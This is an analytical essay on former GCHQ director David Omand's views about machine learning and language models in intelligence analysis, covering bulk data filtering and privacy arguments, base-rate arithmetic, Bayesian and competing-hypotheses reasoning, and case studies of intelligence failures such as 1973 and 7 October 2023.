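# David Omand on AI and machine learning in intelligence analysis

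## Who David Omand is and how he describes intelligence analysis

Sir David Omand is a former British civil servant who directed GCHQ, the UK agency that intercepts communications and breaks codes. He now teaches and writes about intelligence. Much of his writing concerns intelligence analysis, which means working out what is happening, why, and what may follow, using incomplete and sometimes deceptive information, for someone who has to make a decision. Since 2013 he has argued publicly about which parts of that work computers should do. Broadly, he thinks agencies cannot cope with the volume of modern data unless machines sift it first, but that people must still explain what the results mean and take responsibility for what the machines do.

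### Career and interests

Omand joined GCHQ in autumn 1969, when intelligence was "an entirely analogue affair", as he recalled in *The espionage revolution*, an essay for Engelsberg Ideas. He told Van Puyvelde (2020) in *Profiles in intelligence* that he had given up a funded PhD place in mathematical modelling under uncertainty. He returned to run the agency in 1996–97 (he puts his return at 1995 in the same interview), just as digital communications were becoming a usable source. From 2002 to 2005 he was the first UK Security and Intelligence Co-ordinator, a Cabinet Office post responsible for the health of the intelligence agencies, their budget and the national counter-terrorism strategy.

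Omand also sat for seven years on the Joint Intelligence Committee, which gives ministers and other senior readers the government's agreed assessments on strategic questions. The committee is also central to the system for setting the agencies' priorities. Omand has therefore worked as both a producer and a user of intelligence.

Omand is now a visiting professor in the Department of War Studies at King's College London, where he researches generative AI and machine learning as aids to traditional intelligence methods, according to King's College London's *Professor Sir David Omand GCB*. He knows from experience how an assessment reaches a minister. He left government long before current AI systems existed, so his knowledge of language models presumably comes from study, teaching and the advice he still gives.

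Omand also has commercial interests. He sits on the advisory board of Paladin Capital, which invests in cyber security start-ups, and in December 2019 he was senior independent director of Babcock, a defence engineering company that his current King's profile does not mention. His critics emphasize these ties. Glenton (2026), in a hostile piece for the left-wing site The Canary, cites the Campaign Against Arms Trade for a further tie to the arms company Leonardo. These ties do not make Omand's arguments wrong, but they give him a stake in a market that grows when agencies buy new technology.

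### What analysis is for, and what it produces

Asked in 2019 what the academic study of intelligence should be for, Omand began by saying that intelligence improves decisions by reducing the ignorance of the people who have to make them. Secret intelligence does this with information that others, such as dictators, terrorists or criminal gangs, are trying to hide. He has since repeated this description almost word for word. It is a demanding standard, because an agency can collect more information and process it faster without helping any minister make a better decision. Omand told Van Puyvelde that the question that really mattered in the academic study of intelligence, and the most difficult one, was what difference good intelligence actually made.

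The formula also leaves the decision to someone other than the analyst. Omand holds that a sound decision combines a dispassionate analysis of the situation with a sense of what one wants, hopes for and fears. The British government tries hard to keep the two apart until the last moment. The Joint Intelligence Committee tries to be impartial, and ministers, who have the democratic mandate, choose.

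In his 2020 book *How Spies Think*, Omand summarised the analyst's work as four outputs: situational awareness, explanation, estimation and strategic notice (SEES). He started from what an analyst can give a customer (the minister, official or commander who receives the assessment) because he considers the usual textbook model redundant in the digital age, when the work looks more like a network. That model is a cycle that runs from a request through collection and analysis to a report, then repeats. He discussed all four outputs in a 2020 Janes podcast, *Lessons in Intelligence with Sir David Omand GCB*.

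Situational awareness covers what is going on, where and when. After a cyber attack, for instance, the customer wants to know who is inside the network and when and where the defenders spotted the intrusion. Even this can be difficult to establish, because some of the material may be confusing and an adversary may have planted some of it. The first of the book's ten lessons is that our knowledge of the world is always fragmentary and incomplete, and sometimes wrong.

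Explanation means working out why something happened. Omand gives the example of a young man in court, accused of throwing a bottle at a police patrol, whose fingerprints are on the broken glass. The prosecution says that he threw it, while the defence says that a mob running past his house grabbed it from his recycling bin. Omand recommends Bayesian reasoning for such problems. The analyst starts with the odds between two hypotheses and multiplies them by the ratio of how probable the evidence would be under each. The fingerprints are not in doubt, but they are about equally probable under both accounts, so the ratio is close to one and the odds hardly change. Omand told Janes that he regards explanation as the hardest part of the analyst's art, and that it is harder still when the question is why someone attacked a British patrol in Helmand, because the analyst would need to know the local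 languages, culture, history and geography.

Estimation means judging how events may unfold under stated assumptions. Omand dislikes the word "prediction" because it leads customers to expect a crystal ball. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government's scientific advisers modelled the next month of lockdown by assuming, among other things, how many people would wear masks. A slightly different assumption would have produced a different answer, so the customer needs to see the assumptions along with the result. Omand thinks that some things are too hard to estimate, but that a sound account of what is happening and why is still worth having in those cases.

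Strategic notice means learning about something that may happen while there is still time to prepare. Omand again uses the pandemic as his example. He recalls that the risk register the government drew up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 always placed a pandemic among the worst risks for likelihood and impact combined. Nobody could have described the particular virus in advance, but the warning was good enough to justify stockpiling protective equipment, and Britain entered 2020 without enough of it. In *Book Launch* (2020), the transcript of a King's event, Omand said that most of the information needed for strategic notice is in open sources. He would have the Joint Intelligence Committee work out what a distant development would mean for national security if it happened.

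The first three outputs build on one another, so an analyst who misreads why troops are massing will also misjudge what they will do next, however careful the calculations. Analysts work on strategic notice alongside the other three to guard against anything they have missed.

### Secrets, mysteries and complexities

How fully an analyst can answer a question depends on what kind of question it is. Omand borrows the distinction between secrets and mysteries from R. V. Jones, who founded British scientific intelligence in the Second World War, and adds a third category, complexities. His fullest recent account is in *The making of an intelligence failure*, which Engelsberg Ideas published in autumn 2025.

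A secret is an existing fact that an adversary hides. With enough skill, money and help from allies, an agency could in principle obtain any secret, though in practice it gets only a small proportion of those it wants. A mystery is something nobody has decided yet. If an autocrat has massed an army on a neighbour's border but has not decided whether to invade, a spy has no decision to steal. A complexity arises when the outcome depends on how each side expects the other to react. The analyst then has to judge what the autocrat believes the United States or the European Union would do if he attacked, including how he has interpreted any signals meant to deter him.

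Omand did not always distinguish mysteries from complexities so firmly. On the Janes podcast, he discussed Saddam Hussein's tanks on the border of Kuwait in 1990 and called the case both a genuine mystery and a complexity within a few sentences. Under the 2025 essay's definitions, it was both, because Saddam's decision was a mystery and his guess about Washington made it a complexity.

Omand draws no conclusion about machines from this in the essay, but it implies that a computer searching more intercepted messages may well find more secrets, because their traces exist somewhere, though it cannot find a decision that no one has taken. A machine might still estimate what the autocrat will do from his past behaviour or from how similar crises ended, but the value of that estimate depends on assumptions that somebody has to examine.

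### Seven stages from information to action

A successful warning requires more than good analysis. The same essay sets out seven stages, and a problem at any one of them can undo the work done at the others.

1. Information exists that could reveal an adversary's acts, intentions or plans.
2. Human or technical sources spot that information, gain access to it and collect it.
3. Analysts assess it together with everything else they have, from open sources, secret ones and allies, and explain what is going on, especially whether anyone has hostile intent.
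4. Analysts judge, in terms of probability, how events may unfold, and point out less likely developments that would be more serious.
5. The judgements go up to senior customers, clearly and without spin. For strategic intelligence in the UK this is the Joint Intelligence Committee's job.
6. Intelligence chiefs follow up, to make sure that customers have understood what the assessment tells them and what it leaves open, even when the message is unwelcome.
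7. Customers act on the warning, to stop the threat or at least to limit the damage.

(The numbering is not strict. Later in the essay Omand calls the assessment of all sources together the fourth stage.)

Omand describes two uses for generative AI in intelligence analysis. It can extract patterns from large datasets, as existing systems already do when they pick out military targets in overhead imagery. This belongs to the second stage or the start of the third. He also expects it to apply "automated causal reasoning" and so offer analysts alternative explanations to test against the evidence. This use falls fully within the third stage and is a bigger claim. Five years earlier, in 2020, he had spoken of machine learning mainly as a way to filter data and search it for particular kinds of pattern.

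A language model could also put rough probabilities on the outcomes at the fourth stage, or draft the report at the fifth. At the first stage, software has nothing to work on if the adversary has left no trace. The last two stages depend heavily on relations between people. Omand said at the 2020 book launch that intelligence chiefs have to show over time that they do not shape what they report to please anyone, and that ministers owe the agencies some loyalty when things go wrong.

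How much a machine can help depends largely on where the chain usually breaks. In *The enduring value of secret intelligence*, a short article from about the same time, Omand says that one of the places it is most likely to break is in explaining information correctly. Faster collection would not fix that, and could make it worse by giving analysts more to explain.

### Machine learning and language models

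An algorithm, in the simple definition that Murphy (2017) repeats, is a series of computational steps that turns an input into an output. In an ordinary program a person writes those steps, but in machine learning engineers fit the program to examples. To build software that finds rocket launchers in satellite photographs, for example, people first label a large set of images according to whether a launcher appears in them. A neural network, which is a program with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters, then classifies each image. A training procedure compares the result with the label and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can classify photographs that were not in the set. No one writes down what a launcher looks like, which is one reason it can be hard to say afterwards why the network flagged a particular image.

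A large language model is a neural network that learns from text in much the same way. It is first trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a huge amount of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. It writes an answer one fragment at a time. Omand compares the scale of these models with Colossus, the wartime codebreaking computer at Bletchley Park, which had 1,600 valves. OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, had 117 million of what he calls "equivalents", and recent models may have more than a trillion. The comparison is loose because these equivalents are parameters, which are numbers rather than pieces of hardware.

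Omand's primer for Engelsberg Ideas, *The Spying Game Will Find a Use for AI*, dates from about 2023. He was impressed by how well language models summarised material from the web and answered questions that call for expert knowledge. He also warned that they "hallucinate", or make facts up, and that they can reproduce biases in their training data. Their training helps explain hallucination, because a sentence can be a very likely continuation of the text before it and still be false. Omand's view has since changed, and by June 2026 he was describing generative AI, AI that can write complex code, and "agentic" AI, which carries out multi-step tasks, as a technological revolution.

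### Omand's main statements on AI, by date

- 2009: In a paper on data mining in intelligence work, he writes that public trust in the organs of the state will be crucial, as an interview on the Oxford Politics Blog recounts.
- June and July 2013: In the *Guardian* and then at Chatham House, he defends the automated scanning of communications on the ground that computers are not conscious, as Grossman reported in *Automate and chill*.
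- 2014: A commission on drones under his chairmanship concludes that autonomous weapons for ground operations could not comply with the Geneva Conventions.
- 23 October 2014: He tells MPs and peers at the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Privacy and Security Inquiry Public Evidence Session 8* (2014) that computers filter bulk data so that analysts see only authorised material.
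- 13 November 2014: He repeats the case for bulk access by computer in *The role of intelligence agencies in the internet age* (2014).
- December 2019: He tells Van Puyvelde that AI applied to big data is the latest in a long line of technological revolutions in intelligence.
- 28 October 2020: At the launch of *How Spies Think*, he says that the available data exceed human comprehension and call for filtering and machine learning.
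- About 2023: He describes the uses and faults of language models in *The Spying Game Will Find a Use for AI*.
- 15 May 2024: He discusses generative AI and the need to interpret data on a podcast, Technology and Security's *Intelligence, AI, Five Eyes & Resilience with Sir David Omand* (2024).
- June 2025: He writes in *The espionage revolution* that it is difficult to see how officers could make sense of the growing volume of material without advanced AI.
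- Autumn 2025: He suggests in *The making of an intelligence failure* that AI could supply analysts with rival explanations to test.
- 3 June 2026: At the Cheltenham Science Festival, in remarks that became Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, he says that he has changed his mind about autonomous weapons.
- June 2026: He tells the *Guardian*, in an interview that Glenton quotes, that AI might come to make ethically better decisions than humans do.

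## What machines may sift, and whether sifting intrudes on privacy

Omand's case for machine sifting begins with the volume of images. During the Second World War, the photo-interpreter Constance Babington Smith searched for V-1 launch sites by studying a small number of aerial photographs through a stereoscope. Satellites now photograph almost the whole world in high resolution, and no agency could employ enough people to look at all the images. Omand told Janes in 2020 that he would like software to alert an analyst when, for example, a 4x4 pulls up at the front door of a Syrian farmstead known to have links to a rebel group, so that the analyst can look at that one photograph. He thought this was just about possible at the time.

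By about 2023, Omand was writing in Engelsberg Ideas that algorithms could scan thousands of images a minute for changes and unusual activity, and that they beat any human expert at recognising rocket launchers, handwriting or faces. His June 2025 essay there added identifying speakers and finding patterns in very large datasets. In that essay he also doubts that officers could manage without advanced AI, though an agency that needs AI might still cope badly with it.

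He makes the same case for communications. In counter-terrorism and serious crime, he told Janes, agencies have to acquire data in bulk and rely on clever algorithms to filter it. Analysts then see a manageably small amount of information with "a reasonably high probability that it's relevant to an investigation". But he said the algorithms should serve specific investigations, and nobody should roam through the data hoping to find that someone has done something wrong.

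The limit is looser than it sounds, because a specific investigation need not have a named suspect. Omand gave the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament the hypothetical example of a search for Russian paramilitaries in eastern Ukraine whose names and addresses nobody in London knows. The Foreign Secretary would have to authorise the search by its purpose, and Omand called it "trawling". How far such a search differs from roaming depends on how narrowly its purpose is worded.

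It is harder to establish whether bulk searches find people the agencies did not already suspect. A member of the committee said to Omand that in many published cases the individual was already under suspicion. He replied that MI5 and MI6 depend on the products of bulk interception, and would be the first to ask for the money if they thought it was being wasted. His reply is decent evidence that professionals value the material, but it does not show how often a search finds someone new.

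### How good a filter has to be

A "reasonably high probability" is a hard standard to meet when relevant records are rare. In an invented example, an agency holds 10 million records, of which 100 are relevant. Its filter catches 99% of the relevant records and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest.

| Stage | Relevant records | Irrelevant records | Share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
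| After one filter | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| After a second filter with independent errors | 98 | about 10 | about 91% |
| After a second filter that repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms | 98 | about 2,000 | under 5% |

The first filter rarely misclassifies a record, but there are so many irrelevant records that its false alarms outnumber its hits by about a hundred to one. A second filter with the same error rates nearly solves the problem if its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

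Two filters often make the same mistakes. Both may have learned from the same past cases, or may respond to the same habits. The philosopher Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, wonders whether statistics will distinguish a terrorist from a philosopher who studies privacy. A scholar of extremism would probably set off both a filter that scores web browsing and one that scores phone contacts, because the scholar's job explains both patterns. Engineers can make the filters more independent by giving the second a different kind of evidence, such as travel records, but then the agency has to link more data about more people.

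Real filters may also be less strict than the one in the table. In *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, an Alan Turing Institute report, Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) cite earlier Institute research which found that intelligence analysts generally regarded a missed threat as the most serious error and were likely to tolerate more false alarms when time was short or the stakes were high.

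*Computers vs Humans*, by the campaign group Privacy International, cites a training document from the NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, on the communications that remained after the first three stages of automated processing. Only 5% were of definite interest, 20% were definitely irrelevant, and the relevance of the other 75% was uncertain. The group then says that 80% of what analysts open is the private life of ordinary citizens, which the figures do not establish because the relevance of most of the communications was uncertain. Still, the figures differ greatly from what Omand described.

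He adds the condition that training data must represent the population the system will sample. He told Janes that some well-publicised systems had given biased results because their developers could not get the right data, and that people would improve with experience. The condition matters because an error rate holds only for data like those used to measure it. If a filter tested on business email wrongly flags 0.3% of a population that mostly sends chat messages, the 10,000 false alarms become 30,000.

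It is also hard to meet. In the illustration one record in 100,000 is relevant, so a representative sample of a million would contain very few relevant records to learn from, about ten. Developers would have to add known cases, which are the ones somebody happened to catch. Müller points out that all the suspects in a training set might share a feature unrelated to why they were suspects, and the program would learn it anyway.

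Good training data raise a separate privacy problem. Janjeva and colleagues note that an agency has to collect them, often from people of no intelligence interest, and may need to keep them longer than operational data. Longer storage is at odds with Omand's preference for keeping data only briefly. In written evidence dated February 2014 (Omand, 2015, *Evidence for the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament*), he opposed keeping large quantities of data for very long periods before selection and analysis, a practice he attributed to the Americans.

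### "Computers are not conscious"

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents taken by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, which described bulk interception by the NSA and GCHQ. Omand replied in the *Guardian*, in a passage that Grossman quotes. His argument has three premises:

1. The computers that search the material are not conscious beings.
2. They select only what their operators have lawfully programmed them to select.
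3. Human beings see only the material selected.

Omand concluded that it was "wholly misleading" to describe the process as monitoring all our communications. That conclusion also depends on a premise from his 2014 evidence, that observation implies observers, meaning human beings who examine what the population thinks and does. By that definition, GCHQ can have bulk access to the internet without conducting mass surveillance. But in Prospect's *Snowden revelations* (2014), he wrote of an "inescapable moral hazard" in secret intelligence, partly because it can intrude on privacy.

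Omand's favourite comparison is with a bank. He told the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament that an algorithm checks every card payment he makes for fraud, and that he sometimes gets an automated message asking whether he really bought herring in Sweden. A person investigates only if he answers no. He later went further, saying he saw no ethical difference between an authorised GCHQ computer scanning a chunk of the internet and the same material passing through an internet provider's computer.

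The comparison leaves out consent. Customers choose their bank and can expect it to check for fraud. Müller makes consent the test, arguing that a phone company allowed to store call records for billing is not therefore allowed to analyse them for other purposes. An internet provider's computer can deliver a message without assessing the sender.

Grossman, a journalist writing for the Open Rights Group's magazine, accepts the first premise but thinks it is irrelevant. A computer has no curiosity and can't be blackmailed, but the people who write its queries have all the usual human weaknesses. Grossman argues that the consequences for you are what matter, so it is no consolation that no human has read your email if automated processing puts your name on a no-fly list. People also behave differently when they know something is watching them.

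Omand can answer the point about no-fly lists, because in his scheme a person examines each hit before anyone acts on it. The change in behaviour is harder for him to answer. He has cited with approval a suggestion by Lord Neuberger, then President of the Supreme Court, that privacy is partly a matter of free expression, since people who fear that others will find out may not speak at all. That fear depends on what people believe the system can do with their words, and knowing that a computer isn't conscious may not reassure them much.

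Müller raises a different objection, in a paper aimed at American defenders of the NSA rather than at Omand. If the machine understands what it analyses, Müller argues, it has breached privacy. If it does not, a human has to finish the analysis, and that person breaches privacy.

Müller shares a good deal with Omand, because he holds that nobody's privacy suffers until someone understands the information. The dilemma also proves less than Müller wants. In the illustration, a person would look at about 10,100 records after the first filter, and the other 9.99 million would stay unread. Müller makes a better point about those 10,100 when he denies that a flag from a data-mining program is sufficient legal ground for opening someone's communications. This is very persuasive when only one flagged record in a hundred is relevant, but much less so when 91% are. Omand's ethical case therefore depends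 on the quality of the filter more than he acknowledges.

The second premise contains the word "lawfully", but a computer cannot make a search lawful. Privacy International recalls that in 2009 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court learned that the NSA had searched phone records for two and a half years using an improper alert list. Almost 90% of the numbers on it did not meet the required standard of suspicion. The computers presumably did what their operators told them to do. Machine learning adds another difficulty because nobody writes the selection rule, so a lawyer has no rule to approve in advance.

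Omand's answer is institutional safeguards: warrants, certificates that specify what an analyst may see, inspections by a senior judge and audit trails. He told the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament that people would be right to worry about the same data in the hands of an authoritarian government without such safeguards. This is sensible, but an authoritarian government's computers are no more conscious than GCHQ's, so his argument depends on the safeguards rather than on the computers' lack of consciousness.

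As for the third premise, much can happen before an analyst looks. Privacy International argues that by then the computer has listed someone's email and Skype accounts. The agency has also stored the data, in a buffer that Omand said in 2014 lasted possibly a day or two. Jim Killock, director of the Open Rights Group, told the Oxford Politics Blog that GCHQ ran repeated queries on a three-day buffer and kept the metadata (who contacted whom, when and where) for another thirty days.

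Omand's own evidence also contains an exception to the rule that observation needs human observers. He expected face-recognition software to make the use of street cameras "more often a case of directed surveillance", the legal category for covertly watching people in a specific investigation. The software would cause this change even if the number of people watching the screens stayed the same.

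English judges have come close to his view on one point. In 2020 the Court of Appeal considered Mr Bridges's complaint about live facial recognition by South Wales Police. As Janjeva and colleagues recount, the court thought the impact on people whose faces were scanned without a match was negligible, and was no weightier because many others were scanned too. Even a negligible impact involves some intrusion, and critics reply that the court's reasoning doesn't account for the effect of putting a whole crowd under surveillance.

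Omand's best reply to his critics would be to accept that scanning intrudes slightly on a great many people, and to argue that this is justified when the purpose is serious, the filter is accurate and the data is stored only briefly. He would have to give up the slogan about consciousness, but could keep most of his position.

### The cost he had admitted in 2009

Four years before the Snowden documents appeared, Omand (2009) predicted in *The National Security Strategy*, a paper for a think-tank commission, that agencies would increasingly need personal information held in databases, such as airline bookings, biometric data, and financial and phone records. Mining such data, he wrote, "does involve examination of the innocent as well as the suspect" to find patterns worth investigating. Here he treated a machine's search as examination. Searching for patterns is also closer to roaming through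 data than his later language about specific investigations suggests.

The paper became notorious for another sentence, which said that finding out other people's secrets "is going to involve breaking everyday moral rules". The security technologist Schneier (2009), in *Commentary on the UK Government National Security Strategy*, summarised this as an admission that the plan was immoral and would go ahead anyway. That is unfair to the paper, which sets out six tests for intelligence work, including proportionate methods, proper authority and a reasonable prospect of success. Omand thought that the rules of private life cannot fully govern intelligence, so it needs rules of its own. But one of his tests, that secret methods should be a last resort, is hard to reconcile with bulk access, where a system scans traffic all the time.

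Omand called losing some privacy a hard choice, but greatly preferable to tinkering with the rule of law. In an interview in the International Business Times (*UK must pry on data to block threats*), he said that good advance intelligence lets the state use "the rapier, not the bludgeon". He also thought everything depended on public trust. Ken Macdonald, a former Director of Public Prosecutions, replied that trust could not survive such a system. The Oxford Politics Blog quotes him as saying that putting suspects and people suspected of nothing in the same category is a hallmark of authoritarianism.

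The early evidence on public trust favoured Omand. He cited a poll from January 2014, about seven months after the first Snowden stories, in which 71% of British adults wanted the government to prioritise reducing the threat from terrorists and serious criminals even if this eroded privacy. About two-thirds backed monitoring the communications of the public at large for that purpose. It is an odd poll for him to cite, because he denied that any such monitoring took place. Most respondents expected that it did, and some of them may have felt resigned to it rather than trusted the government.

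### Machines that summarise what they read

The system Omand defended in 2013 and 2014 was fairly simple. Computers looked for selectors, such as the internet address of a suspect's phone, and pulled out the communications that matched. A language model could take a month of someone's messages and write a paragraph about their health, debts and friendships.

Omand's first premise might still hold, since one can argue that language models are not conscious either. Müller's dilemma becomes weaker, because he assumed that a machine without understanding would need a person to complete the analysis, and a language model can complete much of it whether or not it understands anything. Omand therefore avoids the dilemma, but the intrusion is worse, because the machine can now work out the kind of thing that people most want to keep private.

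The third premise is harder to defend. An analyst who reads a summary of a thousand messages learns what was in them without opening any, so saying that nobody had seen the messages would be true but misleading. The premise should instead be that nothing derived from a message should reach a person unless the warrant covers that message.

Inferences from metadata need similar treatment. Omand explained that, under the law of the time, an analyst without a content warrant could learn that a suspect had visited Google but not what the suspect had searched for. He valued this limit as a protection, but he conceded to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament that there was "something in" the objection that repeated calls to Alcoholics Anonymous reveal a lot on their own. A model that infers illness or infidelity from contacts alone would technically comply with the limit but bypass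 the protection it was meant to provide.

The framework that Janjeva and colleagues published in May 2023 is a better guide here than the argument about consciousness. It sets out questions for judging whether automated analysis is proportionate, grouped under datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources. Its remarks on language models concern their training data, but several of the questions apply directly to a model that reads intercepted messages. For example, officials should ask at what point a person inspects intermediate results, and whether one automated filter feeds another system before anyone has checked its output.

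The 14 people interviewed for the project, mostly from government and law enforcement, disagreed about whether machines intrude less than humans. One shared Omand's view that it matters that no human is aware of a machine's initial selection. Another said that if you wouldn't let a human do something, you shouldn't let a computer do it. Janjeva and colleagues leave the question open and recommend that agencies monitor the cumulative intrusion from systems that feed into one another. For example, one model might summarise messages, a second score the summaries and a third request more data about the people with high scores. The agency would then hold a file on each of those people before any analyst had seen anything.

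Rewording the third premise also creates a practical problem. Language models sometimes make things up, as Omand has warned, and the obvious remedy is to check the summary against the original messages. An analyst without authority to open those messages cannot do that, and an invented remark in the summary might be the only reason to ask for a warrant.

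## Why finding patterns is not the same as explaining them

Even with a perfect filter, an analyst would still have to work out what the selected messages mean, which Omand thinks is the harder job. In his 2025 essay on intelligence failure for Engelsberg Ideas, he wrote that data have no meaning of their own, only the meaning an analyst projects onto them. On the Janes podcast in 2020, he said that "facts are dumb" and that correlation is not causation.

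In the early 1980s, KGB officers in London had to count how many lights stayed on late at the Ministry of Defence. Moscow thought more lights meant Britain was more likely to be planning a strike on the Soviet Union. Jones (2026), in *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar*, retold the story and doubted that the lights had ever been a good indicator. A camera and a simple program could count the windows more reliably than any spy, but the count would be no more useful. Officials also stay late for budgets and parliamentary questions, so Moscow needed to know how many lights would be on if Britain was not planning a strike.

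Finding a pattern and interpreting it are less separate than Omand suggests. The alert he describes for a 4x4 arriving at a Syrian farmstead is useful only because someone has already connected the farm with a rebel group and decided that a visitor might matter. People therefore build much of the interpretation into the program before it processes any photographs.

### The bottle in numbers

Omand gives no probabilities for his courtroom example, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the court initially considers it equally likely that the young man threw the bottle or that a mob took it from his recycling bin.

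To use the equation in Omand's book, which the College of Policing's *How spies think* calls "fiendish-looking", the court only has to multiply those odds by the ratio of how probable the evidence is under each story. If the defendant's fingerprints had a 90% chance of turning up on the glass under either story, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. Finding his prints on ten more fragments would not change the odds, because they would be just as likely under the mob story.

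Now suppose a video shows someone in a jacket like his at the front of the crowd, and that such footage had a 60% chance of existing if he threw the bottle and a 10% chance if he did not. The footage is six times more likely if he threw it, so even odds become 6 to 1, and the probability that he threw it rises to six in seven, or about 86%.

The calculation goes badly wrong if nobody thinks of the bin. Consider the fingerprints alone, with only one alternative to his guilt, which is that a stranger threw a bottle that came from somewhere else. His prints would be on such a bottle perhaps one time in a thousand. The ratio is now 900, and even odds become a 99.9% probability that he threw it. If the bin is added as a third explanation, with the same starting probability as each of the other two, the figure falls to 50%. The evidence and the arithmetic are sound in both cases. A computer given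 only the first two explanations would reach the same wrong answer as a person.

In court, the defence lawyer's job is to offer another explanation of the evidence, but an analytic team has nobody in that role unless its leader appoints someone. Omand recommends that the leader of a group drifting towards agreement stop the discussion and ask some members to make the case against. He adds that they need to be able to do this without being labelled troublemakers.

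### Counting the evidence against

Omand told the interview site Thought Economics in late 2020 that analysts choosing between several explanations should prefer the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence apparently in its favour. Supporting evidence is easy to find because the same fact often fits several explanations, as the fingerprints do, but one solid piece of contrary evidence can disprove a hypothesis.

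Omand recommends analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts set each item of evidence against every explanation and look for conflicts. The surprise attack on Israel by Egypt and Syria on 6 October 1973, during Yom Kippur, shows both the strength of the method and its main weakness. Egypt had repeatedly mobilised its reserves and stood them down again to confuse Israeli intelligence. The head of Israeli military intelligence calculated that Egypt and Syria could not defeat Israel without new Russian fighters and air defences. He saw no sign of these arriving, so he discounted an attack. President Sadat of Egypt had made the same calculation and chosen a smaller aim, which was to retake territory lost in 1967 and negotiate from a better position.

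| Evidence before the attack | Exercise or bluff | War to defeat Israel | Limited war for territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt mobilises its reserves and stands them down | Fits | Fits, as deception | Fits, as deception |
| No new Russian fighters or air defences | Fits | Strong evidence against | Fits |

The intelligence chief was right to rule out a war to defeat Israel, but wrong to conclude from this that no attack would come. He had left out the last column, a limited war. The rule cannot distinguish a limited war from a bluff, so he should have told ministers that both were possible.

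The rule also works poorly for theories that no evidence could count against. James Jesus Angleton, who ran counter-intelligence at the CIA, became convinced of a Soviet master plan, and his suspicions spread to Peter Wright of MI5. Wright decided that the prime minister, Harold Wilson, was a Soviet agent. To explain why MI5 had not exposed Wilson, he had to believe that its director general and deputy director general were Soviet agents too. Omand calls this way of turning each objection into part of the plot circular logic. His rule therefore needs the further condition he gave Thought Economics, that an explanation should not bring in extra hypotheses to make it work. The condition matters even more for language models because they can produce elaborate stories in any quantity.

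People can also bias their analysis, usually without noticing. The College of Policing review highlights Omand's account of "disconfirmation bias", the habit of scrutinising unwelcome evidence harshly while accepting welcome evidence easily. An analyst who does this will always find little evidence against the favoured theory. Omand joined the Joint Intelligence Committee in September 2002, before the invasion of Iraq. He says its members made such mistakes about Saddam Hussein's weapons, explaining away evidence that did not fit and interpreting ambiguous evidence in the worst possible way.

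### Which failures better sifting could mend

Better sifting might have helped before the attacks of 11 September 2001. That August, instructors at a Minnesota flying school told the FBI about Zacarias Moussaoui, who wanted to learn to fly commercial jets but took little interest in landing them. Al Qaeda intended him for a later operation, but Omand thinks the report could have begun to expose the September plot if someone had combined it with other clues emerging at the time. Software that links reports across offices is good at making such connections, but a person would still have had to ask why a student pilot might not care about landing.

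In 1973, sifting more data could have made things worse. Each time Egypt mobilised and no war followed, observers had another reason to ignore the next mobilisation. A program trained on that record would have learned that mobilisation did not lead to war, which is what Egypt wanted observers to believe. Israel needed another explanation of the same facts, and a model asked to list Sadat's possible aims might well have included a limited war.

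The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 is harder to classify. Omand relies on Israeli media reports that military intelligence saw Hamas fighters training and carrying out reconnaissance, and that the army obtained a plan of attack. Senior officers apparently dismissed this as posturing, meant to keep up morale and provoke the Israelis. They had judged that Hamas had neither the capability nor the intent for a major attack, so they issued no warning and made no contingency plan. Posturing is a fairly good explanation for exercises in view of the border but a weaker one for a secret plan, unless the planning was itself for morale or Hamas wanted Israel to find the plan.

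So Israel apparently had the information and misread it. In his article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, Omand adds that leaders who overestimated the success of their own policy probably influenced the misreading. The Israeli cabinet's approach to Hamas in Gaza was supposed to have removed the risk of such an attack. A language model could have given the officers a rival explanation, but they already had the attack plan and had discounted it.

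Leaders sometimes reject a warning that analysts have got right. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and Britain published unusually specific intelligence about Russian preparations and the likely timing. Omand says that French and German officials and President Zelensky did not fully accept it. He also suspects that the FSB, Russia's security service, failed to warn Putin how fiercely Ukrainians would resist because it knew he would be angry. Software might have estimated that resistance correctly, but somebody would still have had to tell Putin.

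### Undecided minds and human sources

Some questions do not have an answer yet. Omand gives the example of a lone attacker, who may hold extreme views but show no sign of violence until a personal crisis or online propaganda suddenly changes that. A terrorist group preparing a complex plot leaves traces, but someone who has not yet decided to attack has made no preparations for a filter to find.

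This limits human and machine forecasters alike, and a standard measure called the Brier score shows how. It squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. Suppose that an autocrat has not made up his mind, and that the best estimate anyone could make from the available information is a 30% chance of invasion. If that estimate is accurate, a forecaster who says 30% will average 0.21 over many such cases. One who says 90% will average 0.57. Writing p for the true probability and q for the forecast, the average is:

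(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Greater skill shrinks the first term but not the second. A better machine could therefore improve the forecast from 0.57 to 0.21, a large gain, but could not improve it further without new information.

A human source can supply new information. Omand wrote in another Engelsberg Ideas essay in June 2025 that there is "no substitute for the well-placed human source" who can explain a closed society and what motivates its leader. He told Janes that even good spies close to Saddam in 1990 would not really have solved the mystery. But a source may know whom the leader trusts and how he interprets American warnings, and can go back to ask another question. If the leader discusses these things aloud with three people and never writes them down, searching more intercepted messages will not help much.

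At his book launch, Omand defended spying in general on the grounds that only secret intelligence can reveal what hostile people hide. That argument does not by itself show that analysts need human sources, because it supports interception and hacking equally well. Human sources can also lie, as the Iraqi refugee known as Curveball did before the 2003 war, so analysts have to test their accounts too.

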